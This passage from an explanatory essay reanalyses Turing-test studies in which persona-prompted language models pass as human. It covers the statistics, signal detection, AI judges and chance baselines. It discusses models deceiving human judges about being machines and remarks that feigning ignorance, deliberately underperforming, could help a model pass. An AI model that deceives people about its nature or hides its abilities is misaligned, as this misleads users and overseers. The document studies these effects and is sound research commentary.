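| GPT-4.5, persona | 74–33 (69%) | 111–36 (76%) | 72.8% |
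| Llama, persona | 49–59 (45%) | 90–49 (65%) | 56.3% |
| Llama, plain prompt | 14–39 (26%) | 33–37 (47%) | 38.2% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 18–47 (28%) | 32–44 (42%) | 35.5% |
| ELIZA | 11–49 (18%) | 20–53 (27%) | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 9–45 (17%) | 18–53 (25%) | 21.6% |

These wins and losses add up to 1,023 games. (The text of the paper gives 445 student games where the counts add up to 447, and rounds GPT-4o's rate to 21 per cent. Neither slip matters.)

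Judges were assigned machines at random, so a large difference between two rows within one group of judges must come from the model or its prompt. This is the main advantage over the contests, where both the rules and "the best machine" changed from year to year. Random assignment does not show that the difference would hold with other prompts, other judges or longer conversations.

### ELIZA as a control

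ELIZA uses fixed rules rather than a language model. It looks for keywords in the judge's message and turns them into a reply in the style of a psychotherapist. Both groups identified it as a machine far more often than chance, so their verdicts can't all have been guesses.

Some judges may have been guessing, though. If attentive judges always recognised ELIZA and all the others tossed a coin, ELIZA's win rate of 23 per cent would mean that judges guessed in 46 per cent of games. The true share was probably lower, because many judges who chose ELIZA gave a reason, including one who didn't think an AI would be so rude.

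Coin-tossing could help a mediocre imitator to look as good as a person, but it can't explain GPT-4.5's 73 per cent with the persona.

In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) say they think judges in a sound experiment would recognise a program as simple as ELIZA more than three quarters of the time. They blame the set-up for its score, because participants switched between the roles of judge and witness, took no quiz on the instructions and earned no bonus for a right answer. These complaints are reasonable, and better judges would probably have lowered every machine's score. But ELIZA also won 22 per cent of its games in the 2024 experiment, where each participant had one role and played once, so switching roles can hardly be the main reason.

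With the plain prompt, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Pooling the two groups gives 35 per cent for GPT-4.5 and 23 per cent for ELIZA, with a p-value of about 3 per cent. GPT-4.5 is probably the better imitator even without a persona, but 60 or 70 games per group were too few to show it.

### Checking the significance tests

For most results, the paper reports a z-score, which is the result's distance from 50 per cent measured in standard errors. The standard error is the typical size of a chance deviation. Recalculating the z-scores from the wins and losses reproduces nearly all of them, but several of the p-values beside them are wrong.

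Against the students, Llama with the persona won 49 games and lost 59, a z-score of −0.96. The researchers tested whether the machine did worse than chance, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 17 per cent. The paper reports half that, 8 per cent. In the three cases where a persona model won most of its games, the p-value should be close to 100 per cent, because winning is no evidence of doing worse than chance, but the paper again reports half, 50 per cent. Someone seems to have halved p-values that were already one-sided. In a second test of the same Llama result, the paper gives a z-score of −0.193, apparently because the standard error (0.193) was printed instead.

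None of this makes it easier for a machine to pass. The registered rule passes a machine if its score is *not* significantly below 50 per cent, so a p-value that is too small has the opposite effect.

The main findings hold under two-sided tests on the counts. GPT-4.5 with the persona has a win rate above 50 per cent in both groups, and the p-value is about 0.01 per cent for the students and far smaller for the online workers. The 95 per cent intervals for that win rate are about 60 to 77 per cent for the students and 68 to 82 per cent for the online workers. ELIZA and GPT-4o are clearly below 50 per cent in both groups.

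These tests assume that games are independent, but each judge played four. The researchers reduced this problem by dividing the machines into four sets and giving each judge one machine from each set. No judge saw the same machine with the same prompt twice, so each win rate in the table for one group of judges combines verdicts from different people.

The human witnesses are a bigger worry, because a person who seemed dull or evasive could have lost to the same machine up to four times. Suppose every witness had faced GPT-4.5 with the persona in all four games, and the correlation between those games were 0.2. After the correction for correlated verdicts, the 107 student games would be worth about 67 independent ones, and the p-value would still be only about 0.2 per cent. Llama's result with the students was not significant even before this correction.

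### Students and online workers

Llama with the persona won 45 per cent of its games with the students and 65 per cent with the online workers. If the researchers had tested only students, they would have found the model slightly less convincing than a person, though not significantly so, and if they had tested only online workers, they would have found it decisively more convincing. The gap between the two groups is about 19 percentage points (95 per cent interval 7 to 32), so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

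The pooled figure of 56 per cent describes neither group, because it depends on how many people the researchers happened to recruit from each. UC San Diego's announcement, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, calls that figure statistically indistinguishable from the humans' score. An equivalence test with a margin of 10 percentage points would not support this in either group, because neither 90 per cent interval lies wholly between 40 and 60 per cent. The interval runs from about 38 to 53 per cent for the students and from 58 to 71 per cent for the online workers.

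With the plain prompt, which gave no persona, online workers judged neither GPT-4.5 nor Llama human at a rate significantly below 50 per cent. Researchers testing only that group could have concluded that both models pass with hardly any instructions, but the students correctly identified each model as a machine nearly three times out of four.

All six combinations of machine and prompt did better with the online workers than with the students. Overall, the students were right 61 per cent of the time and the online workers 47 per cent, slightly below the 50 per cent expected by chance. The students asked more questions about logic and mathematics, while the online workers asked more about feelings. But the students were more accurate with almost every type of question, so the choice of questions can't fully explain the gap.

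The researchers suggest that students could exploit what they had in common, such as slang and the best places for lunch on campus. This would help them as witnesses as well as judges. The machine's score in a three-player game depends on its human rival, and when students judged, that rival was another student. A student judge can easily recognise a fellow student who knows the campus, whereas two strangers from a recruitment website may have little in common. The experiment can't separate the effect of better judges from that of more recognisable witnesses, because both came from the same pool.

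The study also gives little help in choosing good judges. No personal characteristic, including age, knowledge of language models and how often people used chatbots, predicted accuracy in both groups. The researchers did not recruit experts in AI or psychology, who they say might do better.

Some AI judges identified the person more often than the human judges did. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, gave various AI systems 557 pairs of conversations from the experiment and asked which conversation in each pair was with a person. The human judges had been right in 54.6 per cent of these games, compared with 77.9 per cent for the language model Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.4 per cent for GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text.

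The persona lowered the language models' accuracy as well. Claude's fell from 96 per cent against AI witnesses without the persona to 59 per cent against those with it, while the human judges' fell from 69 to 40 per cent. The persona hardly affected GPTZero, which relies on statistical patterns in the wording. But GPTZero identified ELIZA, whose text doesn't resemble a language model's, only 59 per cent of the time, whereas Claude identified it every time.

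The comparison isn't entirely fair to people. Hager and colleagues note that the best AI judges were newer than the models they judged and may have seen those models' writing in training. Still, the transcripts contained evidence that most human judges missed. The PNAS paper describes a machine that wins half of its three-player games as "indistinguishable" from a human, but that is true only for judges like these human judges.

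### The choice of prompt

The persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36 to 73 per cent, a gain of 37 points (95 per cent interval about 28 to 47). It raised Llama's win rate by 18 points. In this experiment, adding a few lines of instructions changed the win rate more than switching language models did.

Most of the gap between GPT-4.5's 73 per cent and GPT-4o's 21 per cent comes from the prompt, because GPT-4o never received the persona. News reports that compare the two figures, as they often do, therefore exaggerate the advance between generations. With the plain prompt, GPT-4.5 scored 36 per cent and GPT-4o scored 22 per cent. In the two-player follow-up, where GPT-4o played a character, it passed for human three times out of four.

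The researchers argue that the prompt does not undermine the pass, because every AI system needs some instructions and a language model without any would fail trivially by identifying itself as an AI. Developers could also train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt. This defence seems right, but the result applies to a model together with a character that people had written for it. Benjamin Bergen, one of the researchers, says in the UC San Diego announcement that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what appearing human requires.

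The prompt for the 2024 two-player test told GPT-4 to be young and "kind of sassy", bad at maths and not very knowledgeable, a persona Temtsin and colleagues see as similar to Eugene Goostman's. Such built-in excuses are less effective in the three-player game, because a witness whose flaws can be excused can still lose to a real person. But the real people in these games had no character to play. The researchers who ran the games wonder whether humans would have matched GPT-4.5 if they, like the model, had been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

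A pass with one prompt shows that a model can imitate people well enough to fool these judges, but a model that fails with one prompt might have passed with another. GPT-4-Turbo won one of 37 games using a prompt that required short, formal answers, so its result is limited evidence of how well it can imitate people.

### Five minutes or fifteen

A judge with five minutes for two conversations has little time to follow up an odd answer. The researchers therefore ran a third experiment with 205 new online workers, in which every game lasted exactly 15 minutes. Each person judged two games and was a witness in two. The typical conversation had 22 messages, nearly three times as many as before. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so the researchers used GPT-5 instead.

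| Machine | Won–lost | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, persona | 89–61 | 59% | 51–67% |
| Llama, persona | 84–67 | 56% | 48–63% |
| ELIZA | 16–79 | 17% | 11–26% |

Both language models passed again under the registered rule in these 396 games. GPT-5 did slightly better than its human rivals, with a two-sided p-value between 2 and 3 per cent, or about 5 per cent after correcting for testing two models.

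GPT-5's win rate of 59 per cent was lower than GPT-4.5's 76 per cent among the earlier online workers, but the model changed along with the time limit, so this difference doesn't show whether longer conversations help the judges. Llama had the same persona in both experiments, and its win rate fell from 65 to 56 per cent. ELIZA's fell from 27 to 17 per cent. Neither fall is significant alone, but combining the two tests gives a p-value of about 2 per cent. This is only weak evidence that extra time helps, because the comparison was unplanned and the two experiments used different judges. Even with ten more minutes, the judges did no better than chance against either GPT-5 or Llama.

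Temtsin and colleagues suspect that time limits explain the positive results, since their own judges had no time limit and correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games. But those games lasted 14 minutes on average, almost the same as in the replication, so the time available can't account for most of the gap between win rates of 3 per cent and 59 per cent. The prompt seems a likelier cause, along with the choice of model and judges.

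Rahimov and colleagues changed the length of the test and many other conditions at once. In their simple test, online workers chatted for two minutes with one witness, always an AI, and received a flat 50 cents. In their enhanced test, the judge questioned a person and an AI side by side for five minutes, and the judge and the human witness each earned another 50 cents if the judge was right. Participants also had to pass a short quiz on their instructions. The researchers report that an off-the-shelf language model could pass the simple test but failed the more robust enhanced test.

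This is good evidence that the format can determine the result. It doesn't show which change mattered, because length, comparison, money and the quiz all changed at once. The simple test also had no human witnesses, a flaw Turing warned about in 1952.

### A pass in Finnish

The American experiments were all in English, the language that models handle best. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, which has far fewer speakers and an everyday spoken form that differs markedly from the written one. They registered the hypothesis that judges would identify ChatGPT 5.2 more often than chance. The model would pass if the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance.

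Thirty-six volunteers recruited through Tampere University in May 2026 completed the experiment. Each was the judge in one game and the human witness in another. The judge typed a question, saw the two answers side by side, and said which came from the human and why. After at least three questions, the judge gave a final verdict. Games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes.

To reduce their influence on the result, the researchers asked the model to write its own prompt. It wrote instructions to play a Finnish student or working adult who writes casually, forgets details and avoids balanced arguments. The researchers added only an instruction to make each answer about as long as the human's. This removed an obvious clue, but it also gave the model information about the human's answers that a machine in the test would not normally have, and the researchers accept that this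 may have helped it.

In the 36 games, the judges were right 17 times and wrong 16 times. The researchers counted the other three verdicts as undecided because the judges gave them the lowest confidence rating. Each judge scored 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 if undecided, and the average was 0.03. With a p-value of 86.5 per cent, the result was very close to what guessing would produce, and Segersven and Henttonen declared a pass.

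The scores have a standard deviation of 0.97, so the standard error of their average is 0.97 / √36, or about 0.16. The 95 per cent interval therefore runs from about −0.30 to 0.36. Judges who were right 68 per cent of the time and wrong 32 per cent would average 0.36. The results are compatible with judges who identify the machine about two times in three, and also with judges who do so only about one time in three. If the true accuracy were two in three, an experiment of this size would fail to distinguish it from chance roughly half the time.

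This experiment did not include ELIZA as a check on careless judging, but the judges' reasons suggest that carelessness alone does not explain a score near chance. In 23 of the 178 individual question rounds, judges cited colloquial Finnish as the mark of a human. They were right in two of these rounds, wrong in 15 and undecided in six. Judges guessing at random would almost never be wrong so consistently. These judges had noticed a real difference between the answers but drawn the wrong conclusion from it, because it was usually the model that wrote colloquially. Segersven and Henttonen identified this pattern after seeing the data, so it needs to be tested on new data, but it is more informative than the overall score.

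The verdicts on single questions also narrow the range of plausible accuracy a little. Judges were right in 66 rounds, wrong in 70 and undecided in 42. Averaging the scores for each judge, and counting each undecided round as half right, gives a 95 per cent interval for accuracy of roughly 40 to 57 per cent. This interval applies to judging one pair of answers, which should be harder than judging a whole conversation.

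The researchers had also predicted that Finnish judges would do better than American ones, and on the raw figures they did. The Finnish judges were right in 52 per cent of decided games, whereas the American judges were right about GPT-4.5 with its persona in only 27 per cent and about GPT-5 in 41 per cent. But the model, the prompt, the time limit and the judges all differed, so language may have played no part in the gap. To find out, researchers would have to test the same model in both languages under the same rules, and detecting a difference of 10 percentage points would take about 390 games in each language.

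## Whether a pass reflects good imitation or weak judging

If a machine wins half of 10,000 three-player games, luck can't explain the result. The machine's messages may resemble a person's so closely that nobody could tell them apart, or they may differ in ways that a better judge would have noticed. Another 10,000 games with the same sort of judges would give a more precise estimate of the win rate, but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

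*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a failure of encoding, in which the text contains no information about its source, from a failure of readout, in which the text contains that information but the judge doesn't use it. Only a failure of encoding means the imitation would pass with any judge. Researchers can test for a failure of readout by giving the same texts to another judge, such as a language model or a statistical classifier. If any judge reliably identifies the machine, that proves the texts contained information the first judge didn't use. If every judge fails, a failure of encoding is still unproven, because the texts may contain a trace that none of them could use.

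### Sensitivity and bias

A judge's verdicts depend on how well the judge tells people from machines and on how readily the judge says "human". Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, measures these separately. It assumes that each witness leaves the judge with an impression of humanness, and that the judge says "human" if the impression is strong enough. Sensitivity (d') is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average impressions that people and machines leave. The criterion (c) describes how strong an impression the judge requires.

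Suppose two judges each question 100 people and 100 machines in two-player games. A trusting judge accepts 80 of the people and 50 of the machines as human. A suspicious judge accepts 50 of the people and 20 of the machines. The machines' win rate is 50 per cent with the trusting judge and 20 per cent with the suspicious one. To calculate sensitivity, we convert each share into a z-score, its position on a standard normal curve:

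d' = z(share of people accepted) − z(share of machines accepted)

The z-scores of 80, 50 and 20 per cent are 0.84, 0 and −0.84, so d' is 0.84 for both judges, which means they are equally good at telling machines from people. The criterion is minus half the sum of each judge's two z-scores, which is −0.42 for the trusting judge and +0.42 for the suspicious one. A judge who can't tell the witnesses apart has a d' of zero, however trusting the judge is. A negative d' means the judge can tell machines from people but tends to mislabel which is which.

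Accuracy is not a safe substitute for d', because it also depends on how trusting the judge is. Both of these judges are right 65 per cent of the time. An extremely trusting judge with the same sensitivity, who accepted 95 of the 100 people as human, would also accept about 79 of the 100 machines and be right only 58 per cent of the time.

The acceptance rates in the 2024 two-player experiment give a d' of about 0.34 for GPT-4 and 1.21 for ELIZA. The judges had some ability to detect GPT-4, but comparing its 54 per cent win rate with a coin toss would not show this.

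### Human and GPT answers to the same stories

Zhao and colleagues used the Strange Stories test, in which people read short scenes involving deception, irony or misunderstanding and explain what a character is thinking or doing. The researchers paired human answers with AI answers to the same story, making 119 pairs with GPT-4 and 120 with GPT-5. They kept only answers that had earned full marks, so judges couldn't identify the AI's answer by looking for mistakes.

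The researchers recruited 3,824 people to judge one pair of answers each. Some had to pick the AI answer and others the human one, and every pair was shown in both orders. GPT-4 and GPT-5 did the same task, each on pairs whose AI answer came from that same model.

| AI answers from | Judge | d' when looking for the AI answer | d' when looking for the human answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | People | 1.36 | 1.10 |
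| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| GPT-5 | People | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

Very roughly, people were right three times in four with GPT-4's answers. With GPT-5's answers, they were right about two times in three when looking for the AI, but only about 55 per cent of the time when looking for the human. GPT-5 as a judge was right about nine times in ten. The researchers calculated d' separately for each pair, from eight verdicts, with a standard correction for tiny samples. This correction limits even a perfect judge to 2.56, so GPT-5's d' may look modest given its accuracy.

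To measure encoding, the researchers trained a simple classifier on 12 features of the text, including length, typing errors, repetition and punctuation. It separated GPT-4's answers from human ones with 98.3 per cent accuracy and GPT-5's with 92.5 per cent. The newer model's answers were somewhat closer to human writing but still easy to identify. Some of the classifier's accuracy might come from quirks of the 120 pairs it was fitted to. But GPT-5 distinguished the answers nearly as well without training on those pairs, so the text did contain real traces of machine writing.

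People's near-chance score at finding the human answer was thus mostly a failure to use the available cues, probably because many relied on an outdated one. GPT-4's answers were noticeably longer than people's, and judges who suspected the longer answer did well. GPT-5's answers didn't stand out by length, but they had denser punctuation and fewer typing errors. Many judges still relied on length. People who used chatbots at least a few times a week were better at spotting the AI answer, and gave more weight to punctuation and typing errors. Judges seem to learn what AI writing looks like from the models they know, so their skill goes out of date as models change.

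As a judge, GPT-4 seems to have favoured the longer answer whether it was asked to find the AI or the human. This helped it find the AI but made it worse at finding the human. It also tended to choose whichever answer came first.

The comparison between model generations is imperfect because the human answers came from different people in the two halves of the study, and GPT-5 never judged GPT-4's answers. The models were also not told to sound human, so a persona might have removed some signs that a machine wrote their answers. But the central finding doesn't depend on these limitations. People and GPT-5 read the same pairs of answers, and only GPT-5 could reliably tell which was which.

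GPT-5 was less good at explaining its verdicts. It usually named features that predicted its choices, but it sometimes got their direction wrong. For example, it described greater detail as a sign of AI, but in its choices it treated detail as a sign of a human. An AI judge's stated reasons are therefore weak evidence of which features led it to identify the machine.

### Six tasks in language and vision

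*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026) is a much larger study that goes beyond stories. The team collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI models on six tasks, then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and ten AI judges. In most tests, the judge saw a single answer or a finished conversation and said whether it came from a human or a machine. The team's 2025 manuscript, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, gives the rates for each task, from which d' can be calculated.

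| Task | People accepted as human | Machines accepted as human | d' of human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions for images | 67% | 54% | 0.34 |
| Word associations | 58% | 53% | 0.13 |
| Conversations | 66% | 53% | 0.34 |
| Naming an image's main colour | 55% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Naming objects in an image | 53% | 37% | 0.41 |
| Eye movements over an image | 63% | 50% | 0.33 |

Machines passed for human in 54 per cent of caption tests and 37 per cent of object tests. Most of this 17-point gap came from judges being more willing to say "human" when they read a caption, rather than from better imitation. The judges' sensitivity, or ability to tell machines from humans, was nearly the same in both tasks.

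The low sensitivity was again partly due to judges missing differences that were present in the answers. Simple classifiers that the researchers trained on the same answers reached a d' of about 1.5 for captions, 1.9 for objects and 1.6 for eye movements. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Can You Spot the Bot?* reports that a classifier caught 91 per cent of the machine answers for word associations, while people caught 47 per cent. In conversations, BlenderBot was the hardest chatbot for people to detect but the easiest for the classifier. People did better than the classifier only at colours.

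The comparison was uneven, because the classifiers had seen thousands of labelled examples and most of the human judges had seen none. When Zhang and colleagues retrained the classifiers on as few examples as people got in a feedback experiment, people did better than the classifiers on captions and colours and about as well on conversations, but still did worse on the other three tasks. A little feedback did not significantly improve the human judges, but 33 AI experts recognised machine answers more often than other people did.

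Some tasks also required judgements that few people know how to make. When the researchers laid the same eye movements over different images, judges were right only half the time, although they usually noticed absurd patterns, such as a gaze that never moved. A machine can pass for human without being very good if its judges don't know what human behaviour looks like.

The amount of information in a text also depends on what the judge is allowed to ask. In a live version of the conversation task, judges questioned a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo through a phone app and identified the machine every time. They could ask personal questions, provoke refusals and notice the timing of replies. In a follow-up with 28 people, which used a Llama model with its safeguards disabled, judges made some mistakes, but fewer in longer conversations. A machine that leaves few traces in small talk may leave many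 under hostile questioning, so a failure of encoding applies only to a particular set of questions.

### When AI judges do worse than people

AI judges can be weak too. Among the systems that Hager and colleagues tested on transcripts of the three-player games, accuracy ranged from 40 per cent for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 89 per cent for the detector GPTZero. GPT-3.5-Turbo's score is too far below 50 per cent to come from guessing, so it must have tended to rate the machines as more human than the people. A method that only counted words scored 47 per cent, while a small language model trained on labelled transcripts reached 78 per cent.

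A researcher who used only GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge would report that these machines seem more human than people, while one who used only GPTZero would report that they usually fail. The persona hardly affected GPTZero's results, so it seems to have misled the other judges without removing the traces of machine writing from the wording.

Speech gives machines more to imitate. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded people talking to nine speech systems and collected 2,968 verdicts from 397 listeners. The systems passed for human between 7 and 31 per cent of the time, while people were judged human 87 per cent of the time in English and 70 per cent in Chinese. The researchers also asked nine AI models to judge the recordings. The models were right 45 per cent of the time on average, compared with 73 per cent for people.

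That 45 per cent is not quite what it seems. The test set also contained artificial dialogues made with text-to-speech software, so two thirds of the recordings came from machines. A judge who always answered "machine" would have scored 67 per cent, more than any of the nine models. Signal detection gives a different picture of some of them:

| Judge | Overall accuracy | Real people accepted | Speech systems accepted | d' |
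|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 70% | 16% | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 58% | 27% | 0.8 |
| SeaLLMs-Audio | 57% | 11% | 15% | −0.2 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 41% | 96% | 73% | 1.2 |

SeaLLMs-Audio had the second-best accuracy of the nine models, but it called nearly everything a machine and had no useful ability to tell people from speech systems. GPT-4o Audio had one of the worst accuracies because it called nearly everything human, yet it separated people from speech systems better than Gemini did. It identified only one in 144 of the text-to-speech dialogues as machine-made.

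Li and colleagues also trained their own judge to rate 18 aspects of each conversation, such as rhythm and emotional tone, before giving a verdict. It was right 96 per cent of the time, and 93 per cent on text-to-speech dialogues, a type absent from its training data. The recordings evidently contained enough information for accurate verdicts, but the off-the-shelf models had failed to use it.

AI judges are cheap to run, so there is little reason to test them on only a few trials, but samples are often small. Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, had nine language models imitate one another. The judge was a copy of the model being imitated and had to say whether it was talking to itself. Most pairings had 25 trials, and pairings among three leading models had 40. In a variant where the imitator could first question its target,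 most pairings had only ten.

If an imitator fools the judge in 15 of 25 trials, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 39 to 79 per cent. For 6 of 10 trials, it runs from 26 to 88 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that results for single pairings are uncertain. Their overall scores for each model are less uncertain, since each combines a few hundred trials.

These trials show response bias too. GPT-5.4 recognised another copy of itself in only 7 of 39 trials, so its success in catching Gemini 3.1 Pro in 36 of 38 came mostly from a habit of answering "not me". Claude Opus 4.6 accepted its own copies in 39 of 40 trials and GPT-5.4's imitation in all 40, so the imitation was convincing, at least to this judge.

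### Seeming human and being competent

Even with sensitive judges and plenty of trials, a pass shows only that the machine can write messages those judges can't tell from a person's. Two results would not make sense if the win rate tracked competence. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o scored no better than ELIZA, a program that can't write an essay or solve an equation. A persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, though it gave the model no information about the world beyond how to behave.

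The Strange Stories answers show most clearly that doing a task well differs from seeming human. All 120 of GPT-5's answers earned full marks, as did 119 of GPT-4's 120. In the human sample collected for the GPT-4 comparison, only 295 of 400 answers did. The models outperformed people, but their answers were still recognisable as a machine's. The difference was milder for the speech systems, which listeners rated close to people for logic and memory but recognised as machines by their flat intonation and excessive agreement.

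A machine can also seem more human by being wrong. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a dog so well hidden in a picture that people take it for a wolf. A model that answers "wolf" imitates people well but is wrong. Among the captioning models they tested, GIT scored higher than BLIP on standard measures of quality, but BLIP was the better imitator. They report almost no correlation between imitation and conventional scores, but they tested fewer than ten models on one task, and a sample that small could hide even a fairly strong correlation. The comparison of GIT and BLIP does show that a model can write better captions by standard measures and still be the worse imitator.

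Judges in the three-player experiment sometimes took ignorance as a sign that a witness was human. One chose a witness because "they didn't know something that any AI should know." *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* reports that verdicts based on a lack of knowledge were among the most accurate, so hiding what it can do could help a model pass. Hayes and Ford objected to the test for this reason in 1995. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) revives their objection and calls the test a measure of "the gullibility of the observer".

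Sometimes, though, we want to measure gullibility. Someone worried about fraud needs to know how often ordinary people mistake a machine for a person, so the win rate with typical judges is the right figure. For the victim, missing signs that GPTZero would have detected is as serious as being fooled by text that contains none.

The best argument for the test as a measure of ability is that a judge can ask anything, notice a weak reply and press the point, and no programmer can prepare for every line of questioning. Conventional benchmarks use fixed questions on narrow subjects, so a model may have memorised the answers or learnt a shortcut. Jones and Bergen make this argument in the PNAS paper, and it is a good one in principle.

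Their judges rarely used this freedom to test ability. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Their reasons for a verdict mostly concerned style and the flow of conversation. A pass in those games is therefore weak evidence about reasoning.

Better support comes from the models that imitated one another. They asked about mathematics, science, facts or code in 63 per cent of the conversations that included a question about substance, style or identity. The four models with the highest scores, which combine skill at imitating and judging, were also the top four on a leading benchmark index. This agreement is striking, even with only nine models, because Mitropolsky and colleagues used no benchmark questions.

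But much of the detection still depended on style. Claude Opus caught the much smaller Qwen3 32B in 24 of 25 trials under the ordinary rules, but in only 7 of 25 when the researchers told it to ignore style and identity. When they also told it to ask difficult questions, it caught Qwen in 15 of 25. The models differed in ability throughout, but the judge needed instructions to look for the difference, and even then missed it 40 per cent of the time.

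*Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2026) accepts that machines have passed the test as first conceived, and treats this as one piece of evidence among many about their intelligence. How much weight it deserves depends on what the judges asked. To measure ability, researchers can keep the open-ended questions but have the judge mark whether each reply is correct or sensible instead of guessing who wrote it. A machine then gains nothing by pretending to be bad at arithmetic. Turing's example of a viva voce, in which a candidate has to defend a sonnet, already worked this way.

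## Chance baselines in tests with fixed answers

When a question has an agreed answer, software can mark the replies, and nobody has to decide whether a person or a machine wrote them. One sitting can then produce dozens or thousands of scored answers instead of a single verdict. But guessing still earns marks, so these tests need a chance baseline as much as the imitation game does.

### McKinstry's yes-or-no test

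In 1997 Chris McKinstry proposed a version of the Turing Test that allows only yes-or-no questions. *The Minimum Intelligent Signal Test (MIST)* (Łupkowski and Jurowska, 2019) quotes his complaint that the original test is "all-or-nothing" and so can't measure small amounts of intelligence in a system still being built. The complaint applies more to the public contests than to Turing's own proposal, which called for repeated trials.

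The organisers of McKinstry's test collect questions that people find easy, such as "Are most cats furry?" and "Is wood harder than diamond?", and record people's answers. About half the answers should be "yes". The machine gets the questions in a new random order each time the test is repeated, and its score is the percentage of its answers that are consistent with human intelligence. The machine can't dodge a question by changing the subject, as Eugene Goostman did.

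A program that answers 20 two-choice questions by tossing a coin gets ten right on average. By the binomial formula, it has about a 2 per cent chance of getting 15 or more right. A Turing Test would need 20 separate games to provide as many results.

### Scores that take no knowledge

If a question has *m* options, a random guess is right with probability 1/*m*. The chance baseline is therefore 50 per cent for yes-or-no questions, 25 per cent for four options and 20 per cent for five. The yes-or-no baseline stays at 50 per cent even if most of the correct answers are "yes", because a coin toss matches either answer half the time.

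If one answer is more common than the others, a program can do better than this by giving that answer to every question. For example, when 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions have the answer "yes", a program that always answers "yes" gets 80 right. This score is the majority baseline, which was 67 per cent for the speech recordings in the previous section. McKinstry's half-and-half rule prevents the problem. Łupkowski and Jurowska used 50 of McKinstry's questions, 25 of which have the answer "yes".

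Examiners sometimes correct a score for guessing. They assume that a candidate knows some of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, which gives:

share known = (score − 1/*m*) / (1 − 1/*m*)

A candidate who answers 40 of 100 four-option questions correctly has a chance-corrected score of (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 20 per cent. Someone who knew 20 answers and guessed the other 80 would get the same result, because about 20 of the guesses would be right. The correction assumes that candidates either know an answer or guess at random. This is crude, because real candidates can often rule out one or two options and guess among the rest.

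Cohen's kappa uses a similar formula but also allows for how often each answer occurs. It measures the agreement between two sets of answers, here the program's and the answer key's:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often the two sets of answers would match by chance if each kept its own proportions of "yes" and "no". If a program says "yes" 90 times on the test with 80 "yes" answers, both answers would be "yes" by chance on 0.8 × 0.9 of the questions and "no" on 0.2 × 0.1, a total of 74 per cent. If the program is right on 78 questions, its kappa is (0.78 − 0.74) / 0.26, or about 0.15.

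| How the program answers | Right out of 100 | Corrected for guessing | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 50 on average | 0% | 0 |
| Always says "yes" | 80 | 60% | 0 |
| Right on 74 of the 80 "yes" questions and 4 of the 20 "no" questions | 78 | 56% | 0.15 |
| Right on 60 of the 80 "yes" questions and 18 of the 20 "no" questions | 78 | 56% | 0.49 |

The last two programs have the same score, which is below the majority baseline. But the last one distinguishes the two kinds of question fairly well, while the other answers "yes" to nearly everything. The ordinary correction for guessing doesn't reflect this difference, and it gives 60 per cent to a program whose answers don't depend on the questions.

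Researchers also use kappa to check whether people agree with one another. Łupkowski and Jurowska asked 137 people to answer McKinstry's questions and another 126 to rate answers that supposedly came from a computer program. Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two people, was 0.79 for the people who answered but only 0.05 for the raters. One rater, shown the answer that Napoleon was dead, objected that a room-mate's cat was called Napoleon. Łupkowski and Jurowska conclude that judging the answers is harder than McKinstry expected.

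The gap probably exaggerates the difficulty. The raters used a five-point scale, so "strongly agree" and the next point down may have counted as disagreement. Kappa also falls when almost everyone gives the same rating. Two raters who each approve 95 per cent of answers at random will agree about 90 per cent of the time, which leaves little room for doing better than chance. The test doesn't need raters anyway, because software can compare a "yes" with the stored human answer.

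### The best of many guessers

Suppose a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems, has 100 questions with four options each. Someone guessing at random would get 25 right on average, with a standard deviation of 4.3. The chance of guessing 32 or more correctly is 6.9 per cent, and the chance of guessing 33 or more is 4.5 per cent, so a program needs at least 33 right to beat guessing at the 5 per cent level in a one-sided test.

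That threshold applies to a program that takes the test once. If 20 guessers take it, there is a 60 per cent chance that at least one will score 33 or more, and their best score averages about 33. A developer who tries 20 prompts and reports only the best result can therefore expect to reach the threshold with a model that only guesses. Reporting only the one judge who was fooled in a Turing Test is misleading for the same reason.

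Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, propose comparing a model's best score across *t* prompts with the best score among *t* random guessers. If *F*(*k*) is the probability that one guesser gets at most *k* questions right, the probability that *t* independent guessers all get at most *k* right is *F*(*k*)<sup>*t*</sup>. The baseline is the best guesser's average score, calculated from this formula. On a test of 100 questions with two options each, the baseline rises from 50 per cent with one guesser to 57.5 per cent with ten. On a test of 1,000 such questions, reaching 57.5 per cent would take more than 10,000 guessers, because guessers' percentages vary much less on a long test.

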